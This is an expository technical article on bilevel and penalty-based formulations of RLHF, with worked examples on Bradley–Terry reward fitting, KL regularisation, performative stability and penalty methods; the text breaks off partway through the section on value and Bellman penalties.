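# Bilevel and penalty-based optimisation for reinforcement learning from human feedback: algorithms, convergence guarantees and their limits

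## What RLHF optimises and what a nested problem is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to train a machine-learning system when people can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices by scoring each output, and the system then learns to produce outputs that score higher. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with this method.

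In bilevel optimisation, one optimisation problem is nested inside another. RLHF has this structure because the score depends on the comparisons, the comparisons depend on what the system produces, and what the system produces depends on the score. A penalty method turns the nested problem into a single one by adding a penalty to the outer loss that grows as the inner solution moves away from its optimum. Gradient descent can then work on both parts together.

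### Three stages and a loop

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the method that later papers use as their reference. They started from GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text but had not been trained to follow instructions. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, hired labellers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. In the second, reward modelling, labellers ranked several outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model (a function that turns a prompt and a response into one number) learned to predict the rankings. In the third, reinforcement learning, the language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model's parameters towards higher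 scores. The third stage uses no human labels, because the reward model replaces the labellers. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

The model under training is the policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each possible response.

Developers can also repeat these steps. As Ouyang and colleagues point out, they can collect new comparisons on the current best policy, fit a new reward model to them, and train a new policy on that. In their own work, most comparisons came from the supervised models and only some from policies trained with PPO. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had already used a loop from the start. Its policy controlled simulated robots and played Atari games, people compared clips of its behaviour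 lasting one or two seconds, and the system repeatedly refitted the reward model to their answers while the policy trained. Collecting feedback during training improved performance and stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

On-policy pairs, which the current policy produces, are common in current practice. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes one open recipe, Tülu 3, that uses about a million of them. He also presents RLHF as one part of a longer sequence of training steps that includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

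### From comparisons to a reward

A comparison gives only an order, and reinforcement learning needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for pairwise contests. Write s for the prompt, a and b for two responses, and r_x(s,a) for the score that a reward model with parameters x gives to response a. Then

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r_x(s,a) − r_x(s,b)])).

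Suppose a scores 3 points more than b. Since exp(−3) is about 0.0498, the probability that a is preferred is 1/1.0498, or 95.3%. A difference of 1 gives 73.1%, and equal scores give 50%. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction because only the difference matters, so a reward of 7 has no meaning on its own. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the probability that one beats the other.

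Fitting the reward model means choosing x to minimise the average of −log P over the choices people made. In the case above, the loss is 0.05 if the labeller picks a and 3.05 if the labeller picks b, so it is about sixty times as large when the model's confident prediction is wrong.

The formula is an approximation. It puts all responses on a single scale, so it cannot represent a group of people who mostly prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. It also implies that the error rate approaches zero as the gap widens, but people still make mistakes on easy cases. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. This correction lowers the 95.3% above to 90.7% and caps the predicted probability at 95%, however wide the gap.

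### What the policy maximises

Reinforcement learning models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. In Lambert's thermostat example, the state is the room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target.

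The return is the sum of rewards over time, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less. With γ = 0.9, a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If it receives no reward for the first three steps while the room warms up, the return is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and the best policy is the one with the highest value.

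RLHF rarely maximises reward alone. A reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it was trained on, and a policy can drift to text that scores well and reads badly. The standard remedy subtracts a charge for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. With y for the policy's parameters, training then looks for the y that maximises

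E[r_x(s,a)] − τ · KL(π_y ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π_y/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. The regularisation weight τ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Many papers, as well as Lambert's book, use β instead of τ.

A small example shows the trade-off between reward and divergence. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, and their rewards are 3 and 0, for an average of 1.5. Shifting the probabilities to 90/10 in favour of the better response raises the average reward to 2.7, with a divergence of 0.368. At τ = 1, this raises the objective from 1.5 to 2.33. Shifting to 100/0 gives a reward of 3 and a divergence of 0.693, so the objective is 2.31, slightly lower than at 90/10. At τ = 4, even the shift to 90/10 lowers the objective,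 from 1.5 to 2.7 − 1.47 = 1.23.

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, include this kind of penalty in the value function by subtracting τ times a regularising term from the reward at every step. They require the discount factor γ to be strictly below 1.

A language model fits this framework in two ways. In the token version, the state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or a piece of one). In the second version, the prompt is the state and the complete response is a single action that receives one reward. This is a contextual bandit, a decision problem with only one step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the bandit version leaves feedback sparse, with a single reward for an entire response. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues for the token version because it matches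 how language models generate text and allows a reward for each token.

Practice mostly follows the bandit view. Both Lambert and *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) give the usual setting as γ = 1 with the full response as the action. This setting is compatible with a theory that needs γ below 1, because the only reward in a one-step problem arrives at t = 0, where γ^0 = 1 whatever γ is. The two do conflict when each token is a separate action. With γ = 0.99 and a reward at the end of a 500-token answer, the first token receives credit for less than 1% of that reward.

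### A nested problem, solved by hand

A government that sets a road toll to raise revenue cannot treat traffic as fixed, because drivers choose their routes after they see the toll. To predict what a toll will earn, it has to solve the drivers' problem first. A bilevel problem has this form:

minimise f(x, y) over x and y, subject to the condition that y minimises g(x, ·).

The outer problem, with loss f, is called the upper level, and the inner problem, with loss g, is called the lower level. In the usual reading of RLHF, the reward parameters x are optimised at the upper level and the policy parameters y at the lower level.

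Take

f(x, y) = (x − 5)² + y²  and  g(x, y) = (y − 2x)².

For any fixed x, g reaches its minimum of zero at the inner solution y⋆(x) = 2x. Substituting this into f gives F(x) = (x − 5)² + 4x², which depends only on x. Its derivative, 10x − 10, is zero at x = 1, so the solution is x = 1 and y = 2, with a loss of 16 + 4 = 20.

Two shortcuts fail on this problem. The first is to minimise f over both variables and ignore the condition. This gives x = 5, y = 0 and a loss of 0, which is unachievable because the inner problem sets y to 10 when x is 5. The second is to alternate between the two variables. With y fixed, the best x is 5 whatever the value of y, and solving the inner problem then gives y = 10. Optimising x again leaves it at 5, so the procedure has converged, but the loss is 100, five times the optimum.

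The chain rule locates the mistake. When x moves, f changes directly and also through the inner solution:

dF/dx = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y)(dy⋆/dx) = 2(x − 5) + 2y · 2.

At x = 5 and y = 10, the direct term is 0, so alternation stops there even though the indirect term is 40. At the true solution, the direct term is −8 and the indirect term is +8, so they cancel. The sum of the two terms is called the hypergradient.

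The error from alternation depends on how strongly the levels interact. If the inner solution were y = 0.1x, alternation would end within about 1% of the best possible loss. If f did not depend on y, the indirect term would vanish and alternation would be exactly right. This is the case when a reward model is fitted once to a fixed set of comparisons, because its loss does not depend on the policy trained afterwards, so that step is not nested. With on-policy pairs, the upper-level loss does depend on the policy, because the policy generates the data. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) argues that earlier RLHF ignores this dependence, since its reward-fitting step treats the comparisons as given even though the policy that produced them depends on the reward.

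### What it means to converge

Language models are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient. A convergence proof bounds how far this process can be from its target after a given number of steps.

The target is usually a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Such a point can be a local minimum, a local maximum, or neither, such as x = 0 for the function x³. In the toy problem, F has only one stationary point, which is its minimum, but this is not guaranteed for losses built from neural networks.

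The convergence rate describes how fast the error shrinks. Gradient descent on F, started at x = 5 with step size 0.05, moves to 3, 2 and then 1.5, halving the distance to the solution at each step. The squared gradient, a common measure of accuracy, starts at 1,600 and falls by a factor of four per step, so it takes 9 steps to get below ε = 0.01 and 12 to get below 0.0001.

O-notation describes this kind of growth without the constants. A method needs O(1/ε) steps if, for small ε, the count stays below some fixed multiple of 1/ε. The toy run needs only O(log(1/ε)) steps, which is why a hundredfold gain in accuracy took just three more steps; under a bound of O(1/ε), the same gain can take a hundred times as many. Shen and colleagues prove a bound of O(λε⁻¹ log(λ²/ε)) updates for their penalty algorithm, where λ is the weight on the penalty. Making ε a hundred times smaller therefore raises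 the bound somewhat more than a hundredfold, and doubling λ somewhat more than doubles it. Chakraborty and colleagues instead bound the error after T rounds by O(1/T), so doubling the number of rounds halves the bound. Neither bound gives the number of steps for an actual training run, since 2/ε and 2,000,000/ε are both O(1/ε).

### Where the formulation came from

The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described this nested structure in 1934, in markets where one firm, the leader, commits to a decision and the others, the followers, respond as well as they can. The leader does best by working out that response in advance, a calculation that alternation omits in the toy problem. Papers on bilevel optimisation still use the terms leader and follower.

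Learning from comparisons developed separately from bilevel optimisation. Christiano and colleagues made it practical for deep neural networks, though others had tried it before. Raters judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the experiments with human raters took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. The paper describes training as a set of processes running in parallel, with no single objective covering all of them.

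Chakraborty and colleagues published that objective in 2023, in what they believe to be the first formulation of RLHF as a bilevel problem. Their algorithm follows the hypergradient and needs second derivatives of the policy's return. In 2024, Shen and colleagues published a penalty method that uses only first derivatives. Both methods make the reward the leader and the policy the follower. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, make the policy the leader because its outputs become training data for the next reward model.

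## Writing preference training as a nested problem, and what its exact solution would be

In the bilevel version of RLHF, the upper level fits the reward and the lower level finds the best policy for it. Chakraborty and colleagues look for the reward parameters x that minimise

L(x) = −E[log P_x(winner preferred to loser)].

Here P_x is the Bradley–Terry probability. The optimal policy for reward r_x generates both members of each pair, and a person picks the winner. The loss therefore depends on the parameters x both through the scores that predict each choice and through the policy that generates the pairs.

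In the robotics tasks that Chakraborty and colleagues study, each member of a pair is a sequence of states and actions, and its score is the sum of its rewards. For a language model, each member can be a complete response. Their framework also allows other upper-level objectives, which can combine any measure of the optimal policy's behaviour with a term on the reward parameters. RLHF is the special case in which the measure is how well the reward predicts human choices.

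Shen and colleagues use the same comparison loss but keep the policy parameters y as a separate variable:

minimise f(x, y) over x and y, subject to y maximising the regularised return under r_x.

The loss f averages over pairs that the policy π_y generates. Keeping y explicit later allows a penalty to replace the constraint. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that each reward has only one best policy, which they note limits them to simple policy classes, such as a table with a separate entry for every state and action. Shen and colleagues instead prove that the best policy is unique whenever the regularisation weight τ is above zero.

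Both formulations idealise the training loop that Christiano and colleagues built. Their system kept labelled pairs in a buffer, so the reward model learned partly from the behaviour of older policies, and the reward kept changing while the policy trained. In the nested problem, every pair comes from a policy that is already optimal for the current reward.

### The best policy for a given reward

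For a language model that gives one complete response per prompt, the lower level has an exact solution. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, apply the nested formulation to this case, with the usual KL penalty. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward, a formula that *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) also uses:

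π(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/τ) / Z.

The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. With rewards of 3 and 0, a uniform reference and τ = 1, the odds are exp(3) to 1, or about 20 to 1, so the policy gives the better response 95.3% of the time. This split maximises the objective in the earlier example, which has the same rewards, raising it to 2.36.

The formula also works in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

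r(a) = τ log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + τ log Z,

so a policy determines its reward up to a constant, and the constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) relies on this to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Shen and colleagues observe that substituting the formula into their nested problem gives the DPO loss, with one difference. DPO uses a fixed dataset of pairs, while the pairs in the nested problem change with the policy. Ding and colleagues build their method on the same substitution.

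### The dependence that ordinary fitting drops

Ordinary RLHF holds the pairs of outputs fixed while fitting the reward. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that this gives "an incorrect objective", because a different reward would have led people to compare different outputs.

The product rule shows what the fitting step leaves out. Write ℓ_x for the loss on one pair and p_x for the probability that the optimal policy produces that pair. The upper-level loss is the sum of p_x · ℓ_x over all pairs, and its derivative is

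dL/dx = E[dℓ_x/dx] + E[ℓ_x · d(log p_x)/dx].

The left-hand term improves predictions on the current pairs, and ordinary fitting uses only this term. The right-hand term changes which pairs appear, because changing the reward changes the policy. Descent along the full derivative therefore makes high-loss pairs rarer and low-loss pairs more common. Alternation missed this same indirect effect in the toy problem of the previous section.

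Chakraborty and colleagues criticise existing RLHF for omitting the term for the policy's response to the reward, and for using a loss that is not written as an average over the optimal policy's own behaviour. Collecting fresh comparisons from the current policy largely addresses the second problem but not the first, because each fit still treats those comparisons as fixed.

The objection is mathematically correct, because ignoring the right-hand term gives the wrong gradient for minimising L. But the reward that minimises L may not be the one people want. L is an average prediction loss, so training can lower it either by predicting better or by producing pairs that are easier to predict.

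### A problem with two responses

The following calculation, which does not come from any of these papers, uses the smallest case in which a policy has a choice, one prompt with a better and a worse response. The true utility gap is 3, and people follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so they prefer the better response 95.3% of the time. The reference policy is uniform and τ = 1. The policy draws both members of each pair independently, and if it draws the same response twice, the person flips a coin.

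Let d be the learned reward gap. The optimal policy gives the better response with probability

q = 1/(1 + exp(−d)),

and the two members of a pair differ with probability w = 2q(1 − q). An identical pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.693, whichever way the coin lands, because equal scores always give a predicted probability of one half. With τ = 1 and a uniform reference, q is also the predicted chance that a person prefers the better response. The average loss on a differing pair is therefore

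C(d) = −0.953 log q − 0.047 log(1 − q),

and the upper-level loss is

L(d) = (1 − w) · 0.693 + w · C(d).

| Learned gap d | Policy gives better response | Pairs that differ | Loss per differing pair | Upper-level loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1.16 | 76.1% | 36.3% | 0.328 | 0.560 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 21.0% | 0.222 | 0.594 |
| 3 (true gap) | 95.3% | 9.0% | 0.191 | 0.648 |
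| 5 | 99.3% | 1.3% | 0.244 | 0.687 |

The upper-level loss is lowest, at about 0.560, when the learned gap is near 1.16, rather than at the true gap, which gives the best predictions on differing pairs. A reward model with a gap of 1.16 predicts that people prefer the better response 76.1% of the time, but the real figure is 95.3%. The policy trained on that model produces the worse response 23.9% of the time, about five times as often as the policy trained on the true reward.

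The explanation is in the third column. At the true gap, the policy is so consistent that 91% of its pairs are identical, and the choice within an identical pair is random, so no reward can predict it. A smaller gap makes the policy less consistent, so more pairs differ, and choices within those pairs are easier to predict even with a reward that is somewhat wrong. At d = 3, the direct term of the derivative is zero because no other gap predicts the choices better, but the indirect term is +0.041, so a smaller gap lowers the loss. At d = 1.16, the two terms are about −0.07 and +0.07 and cancel.

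The loss is the sum of the randomness in the labels, which no reward model could remove, and the reward model's own error. At the true gap, the error is zero and the randomness accounts for the whole 0.648. At the minimum, the randomness is 0.511 and the error is 0.050. The exact solution therefore has a wrong reward, but its loss is lower because the comparisons are less random.

The size of the distortion depends on how strongly the policy reacts to the reward. At τ = 4 it reacts weakly, and the loss is lowest at a reward gap of 2.40. The policy then gives the better response 64.6% of the time, close to the 67.9% it would reach under the true reward. At τ = 0.5 the loss is lowest at a gap of only 0.67, and the policy gives the better response 79.3% of the time, compared with 99.8% under the true reward. In this two-response problem, the exact solution never gives the better response a probability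 above about 82%, whatever the true gap, for any τ > 0.

Chakraborty and colleagues write their lower level without a regularising term, which corresponds to τ = 0. In this example, the best policy for any nonzero gap would then always give the same response. Both responses in every pair would be identical, so the comparisons would contain no information about the reward, and L would equal 0.693 for every such gap.

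At τ = 1, gradient descent on L also fails if the learned gap starts below about −1.76, where the reward strongly favours the worse response. The gap becomes more negative, and the policy moves towards producing only the worse response, because that reduces the number of pairs on which the reward model is badly wrong.

### How identical pairs count

These results depend on how the average treats pairs whose two members are identical. Chakraborty and colleagues and Shen and colleagues draw both members from the policy and do not exclude repeats, so the coin-flip version is the literal reading of their formulas. Two other conventions are equally simple but give very different answers.

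One is to average only over pairs whose two responses differ. The loss is then C(d) alone, which has its minimum at the true gap of 3. With two possible responses there is only one kind of differing pair, so the policy cannot change the mix of pairs in the average.

This repair does not extend to larger problems. Suppose there is a third response exactly as good as the worse one, and these two always have equal scores. People choose between them at random, so that pair has a loss of 0.693 even though the responses differ. Averaging over differing pairs now puts the lowest loss at a gap of about 3.2. This solution overstates the preference, because a stronger policy produces the unpredictable pair less often. The distortion is now in the opposite direction, but it has the same source. Real language models seldom produce two long responses that are identical word for word, but many pairs are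 close in quality, and people's choices between them are also hard to predict.

The other convention keeps identical pairs in the average and gives them a loss of zero. The average loss is then w · C(d), which is 0.017 at the true gap and approaches zero as the policy collapses onto either response. At a learned gap of −10, the policy gives the worse response more than 99.99% of the time, yet the loss is 0.0009, far below its value for the true reward.

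So of the three ways of treating identical pairs, which an implementer might regard as interchangeable, the first understates the preference, the second gets it right and the third collapses the policy. The choice does not affect ordinary fitting, where the pairs are fixed. Identical pairs then add only a constant to the loss, and the best gap is 3 in all three cases.

### Stable points and optimal points

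Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) distinguished these two kinds of solution in *Performative Prediction*, before anyone wrote RLHF as a bilevel problem. They study models whose predictions change the data they are meant to predict. In their opening example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

D(x) denotes the data that result from using a model with parameters x. A model with parameters x_S is performatively stable if x_S minimises the average loss over D(x_S), with those data held fixed. Perdomo and colleagues call the average loss of x over D(x) the performative risk. A model is performatively optimal if it minimises this risk, which judges each model on the data it produces.

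Their example of a biased coin shows that a stable forecast need not have the lowest expected error. In one version, the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% makes the true chance 75%, so it is accurate and stable, with an expected squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3% raises the true chance only to 76.7%, so it is inaccurate, but its expected squared error is lower, at 0.1833. The error falls because the higher forecast makes the coin more biased, and therefore easier to predict.

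*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) applies these definitions to reward models. Training a policy on a reward and collecting comparisons of its outputs produces the data D(x). Retraining a stable reward model on those data returns the same model. Wolf and colleagues point out that such a model would not be over-optimised, meaning that the policy would not have moved to outputs the reward model scores wrongly. Their formal analysis examines whether repeated training reaches the stable point, but does not compare the reward there with the reward at the optimal point.

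In these terms, ordinary RLHF with repeated refitting looks for a stable point, and the bilevel problem looks for an optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues make the same link to von Stackelberg's leader and follower. When people adapt to a classifier, the leader's best choice is the performative optimum. (Gauthier and colleagues put the policy in the leader's place, which changes whose influence the optimum takes into account.)

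The two-response problem has a stable point at d = 3, while the optimum is d = 1.16. Refitting reaches the stable point in one round from any starting policy that produces both responses, because identical pairs do not affect the fit and differing pairs reflect the true preference. In the toy problem, alternating between the levels looked like a mistake because it ended with a higher loss than necessary. It does so here too, at 0.648 against 0.560, but it also finds the correct reward.

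A later overview with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), divides any fall in performative risk into learning, which lowers the loss on the current data, and steering, which changes the data so that it is easier to predict. In the two-response problem, moving from the true gap to 1.16 raises the loss on the current data from 0.648 to 0.660. The policy then changes in response, and the loss on the new data is 0.560. The learning part is therefore negative, and the whole improvement comes from steering. *Performative Power* (2022) describes the same incentive for a firm that optimises its predictions after deployment. Such a firm can push the population "towards more predictable behavior".

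*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows how general the problem is for forecasts. A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting one's true belief always gives the best expected score when the report cannot affect the outcome. The log loss used to fit reward models is strictly proper. If a forecast can affect the outcome, every strictly proper rule has cases in which the best-scoring report is inaccurate, even if the world dampens the forecast's influence. Under fairly mild smoothness assumptions about that influence, an accurate interior forecast almost never scores best. Performatively stable forecasts are accurate, though.

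RLHF differs from this setting because the learned reward changes only which pairs of responses people see, not which response they prefer in a given pair. A forecast of a bank run, by contrast, can change whether the run happens. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model can represent their utilities, the true reward is the best fit for any mix of pairs, so it is a stable point whatever the policy does.

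### When refitting reaches a stable point

Reaching a stable point is not automatic. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges under three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex, so it curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola. Call the amount of curvature m.
- The gradient of the loss changes smoothly with both the parameters and the data, at a rate of at most b.
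- The data react only mildly to the model. Changing the parameters by one unit moves the data distribution by at most s, where s is less than m/b.

Each refit then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most sb/m. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. If one of the conditions fails, refitting may not converge. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the refitted model alternates between 0 and 1 forever and no stable point exists. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the same three conditions.

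Wolf and colleagues argue that RLHF generally violates the condition on the data, because a small change in the reward can cause a large change in the optimal policy. The size of that change depends on the regularisation weight, which is 0.0001 in their experiments. At that weight, with two responses and a uniform reference, a reward gap of 0.0005 would move the exact optimum from 50/50 to 99.3/0.7. PPO stops well before the exact optimum, so real policies move less, but the theorem gives no guarantee when the optimum is this sensitive to the reward. The two-response problem does not satisfy the theorem's conditions either, and it converges only because its labels follow the assumed model exactly.

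Even when refitting converges, the stable point may be far from the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between them by a multiple of s/m, so the two are close when the data react weakly and the loss is strongly curved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable point has the highest performative risk. This happens for sensitivities between m/(2b) and the limit m/b, where refitting is still guaranteed to converge. The case is a serious objection to refitting where performative risk is the right measure. It is the wrong measure in the two-response problem, because a lower risk there comes with a less accurate reward and a worse policy.

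### The case for on-policy comparisons

The calculation above assumed a reward model that could represent the true preferences exactly and had unlimited data. A real one is reliable only near the text it was trained on, which is the argument for using on-policy pairs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) therefore retrains the reward model on samples from the trained policy, using simulated preferences in place of new human labels. Ding and colleagues give the same reason for replacing a fixed dataset, which can miss the responses that matter for the final policy.

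There may also be no single correct reward to recover. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the best-fitting reward model depends on the policy that generated its data. Suppose people prefer a to b 80% of the time and b to c 80% of the time, but prefer a to c only 60% of the time. A reward model fitted only to the first two comparisons scores a above c by 2.77 points and predicts that people prefer a to c 94% of the time. One fitted only to comparisons of a and c gives a gap of 0.41. No set of three scores matches all these preferences, so the reward must be wrong somewhere, and it is reasonable to want it to be accurate on the responses the policy actually gives.

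These are good reasons to collect fresh comparisons, but repeated refitting already does that. Wolf and colleagues found that refitting on new policy samples brought learned rewards closer to the larger reward model that stood in for human raters. Their procedure held the pairs fixed during each fit, so the result supports using on-policy data but leaves open whether the additional term in the bilevel derivative is useful.

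Ding and colleagues argue that this term helps the policy explore by encouraging it to generate pairs that are as different as possible. In the two-response problem, the share of differing pairs does rise, from 9.0% at the true gap to 36.3% at the exact solution. More varied pairs carry more information per label, which is useful while the reward is still uncertain. In the example, though, the reward is already correct and the added variety consists of worse answers. An exploration bonus would normally shrink as the model learns, but this term stays in the objective and shifts its final solution.

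In their experiments, they applied the term at less than full strength. In tests on a small language model, a coefficient of 0.2 or 0.3 on the added gradients gave the best results with policy-generated responses. For one of these variants, they report that coefficients above 0.4 could make training unstable and reduce performance. A weak version of the term may therefore help training without bringing the policy near the exact solution of the nested problem.

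Steering could also be defended as a way to keep the policy away from responses the reward model misjudges. The loss is high where the reward model makes large errors, so minimising L discourages the policy from going there, which would help guard against over-optimisation. But inconsistency in people's judgements also raises the loss. L adds the two together, so it can't distinguish a response that raters disagree about from one that the reward model misjudges. Asking several people about the same pair would help to separate them, because it gives an estimate of how much disagreement no model could remove.

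Nesting a policy inside a reward problem need not create this incentive. In *From Data to Rewards*, Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025) also choose a reward at the upper level and train a policy on it at the lower level, but they judge the policy by the probability it assigns to a fixed set of real examples. Because the policy does not generate these examples, it cannot make them easier to predict. When the data and the policy are both Gaussian, the exact solution is a reward that penalises deviations less when the data are noisier, and the resulting policy matches the distribution of the data.

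The same change removes the distortion from the two-response problem. If the pairs come from the uniform reference, half of them contain two different responses, whatever the reward is. The loss is then lowest at the true gap of 3, and the policy gives the better response 95.3% of the time. But the comparisons would no longer come from the current policy, and a reward model with limited data would again have to score responses unlike those it was trained on.

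## Replacing the inner problem with a penalty

In the nested problem, the policy must be optimal for whatever reward the upper level chooses. Gradient descent can't maintain that condition, because every step in x leaves the current policy slightly out of date. A penalty method drops the condition and charges for breaking it. It minimises

F_λ(x, y) = f(x, y) + λ · p(x, y),

where p(x, y) measures how far policy y falls short of the best policy for reward x. The shortfall p is zero when the policy is optimal and positive otherwise, and the penalty constant λ is the price per unit.

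In the toy problem from the first section, f = (x − 5)² + y² and the inner loss is (y − 2x)². The lowest possible inner loss is zero, so p equals the inner loss. Setting both derivatives of F_λ to zero gives x = 5(1 + λ)/(1 + 5λ) and y = 2λx/(1 + λ).

| λ | x | y | Upper-level loss f | Shortfall p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 1.667 | 1.667 | 13.89 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 1.078 | 1.961 | 19.22 | 0.038 |
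| 100 | 1.008 | 1.996 | 19.92 | 0.0004 |
| Exact solution | 1 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

The row for λ = 0 shows the earlier shortcut of ignoring the condition. As λ grows, the answer approaches the exact solution from below, because for any finite λ, breaking the condition a little still improves the penalised objective.

The penalty also supplies the term that alternation left out, without requiring us to differentiate the inner solution. The penalty's gradient in x is 4λ(2x − y). At λ = 100, 2x − y is only about 0.02, but the gradient is 7.98, close to the indirect term of +8 in the hypergradient at the exact solution.

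### What earlier penalty theory required

A small penalty is useful only if it means that y is close to an inner solution. Shen, Xiao and Chen (2023), in *On Penalty-based Bilevel Gradient Descent Method*, call p a squared-distance bound if it is zero exactly at the inner solutions and, for some constant c,

c · p(x, y) ≥ (distance from y to the nearest inner solution)²

for every x and y. The toy penalty satisfies this with c = 1. More generally, the gap between the inner loss and its minimum satisfies it under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which says that the squared gradient of the inner loss is at least a fixed multiple of that gap. The inner loss need not be convex, but it can be flat only at the bottom. The multiple also has to be the same for every x, which is what "uniform" means in this literature.

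Gradient descent can fail with some natural penalties that satisfy the definition. Shen, Xiao and Chen give an example with one variable, where f = sin²(y − 2π/3) and the inner loss is y² + 2 sin² y, whose only minimum is y = 0. The slope of the inner loss is zero only there, so the squared slope qualifies as a penalty. However, the squared slope also has a local minimum at y = 2π/3, where f is lowest, and gradient descent can stop at that point however large λ is. Penalising the gap in the inner loss avoids this problem, because the inner loss has a slope of about 2.5 at y = 2π/3, which moves y back towards zero.

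In *On Penalty Methods for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization and First-Order Stochastic Approximation*, Kwon, Kwon and colleagues (2023) compare the penalised problem with F(x), the upper-level loss once the inner problem has been solved. They multiply f by a small number σ instead of multiplying p by a large one, so σ corresponds to 1/λ. Their main condition resembles PL but suits constrained problems. It has to hold only near the inner solutions, though again with the same constants for every x. Given some further regularity, the penalised objective and its gradient then differ from F and its gradient by O(σ), so doubling λ halves the bound on the error. They criticise Shen, Xiao and Chen's result for relating the penalised problem only to a relaxed version of the constraint, and only very near a minimum.

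Reinforcement learning did not fit either theory. The return is not a convex function of the policy, and Shen and colleagues explain in their paper on bilevel reinforcement learning that the known PL-type inequalities for the return are not uniform. For example, suppose a policy with one parameter θ gives the better of two responses with probability q = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), with rewards of 3 and 0 and no regularisation. The return is 3q and its slope in θ is 3q(1 − q). At q = 0.01 the policy falls 2.97 short of the best return, but the slope is about 0.03. As q approaches zero, the slope vanishes while the shortfall approaches 3, so no fixed multiple of the slope can bound the shortfall.

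Requiring the inner problem to be well behaved at every x is also a strong assumption. Jiang, He and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nature of Regularity Assumptions in Bilevel Optimization*, studied inner problems with constraints, such as the rule that probabilities can't be negative. They constructed problems in which no sufficiently small change to the inner loss and constraints makes the usual regularity conditions hold at every x. After a small random change, the conditions hold at almost every x, but the formulas for the hypergradient become numerically unreliable near the exceptions. The two-response problem with τ = 0 is a simple example. The best policy jumps when the score gap passes through zero, and a slight change to the rewards moves the jump but doesn't remove it. Any τ above zero replaces the jump with a slope, though the slope is very steep at the small weights mentioned in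 the previous section.

### The value penalty and the Bellman penalty

Shen and colleagues therefore designed two penalties around the structure of reinforcement learning. Write V_x(y) for the regularised return of policy y under reward r_x, averaged over starting states drawn from a distribution ρ that gives every state a positive probability. The value penalty is the gap to the best achievable return:

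p(x, y) = max over y′ of V_x(y′) − V_x(y).

The Bellman penalty looks at one decision at a time. Let Q⋆(s,a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Let y_s be the policy's probabilities in state s, and h_s the regularising function, such as the KL divergence from a reference policy. The shortfall in state s is

b(s) = max over u of [⟨u, Q⋆(s,·)⟩ − τh_s(u)] − [⟨y_s, Q⋆(s,·)⟩ − τh_s(y_s)],

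where u ranges over all ways of assigning probabilities to the actions and ⟨u, Q⋆⟩ is the average of Q⋆ under u. The Bellman penalty is the average of b(s) over ρ. It charges the policy for its first action only, on the assumption that all later actions will be optimal.

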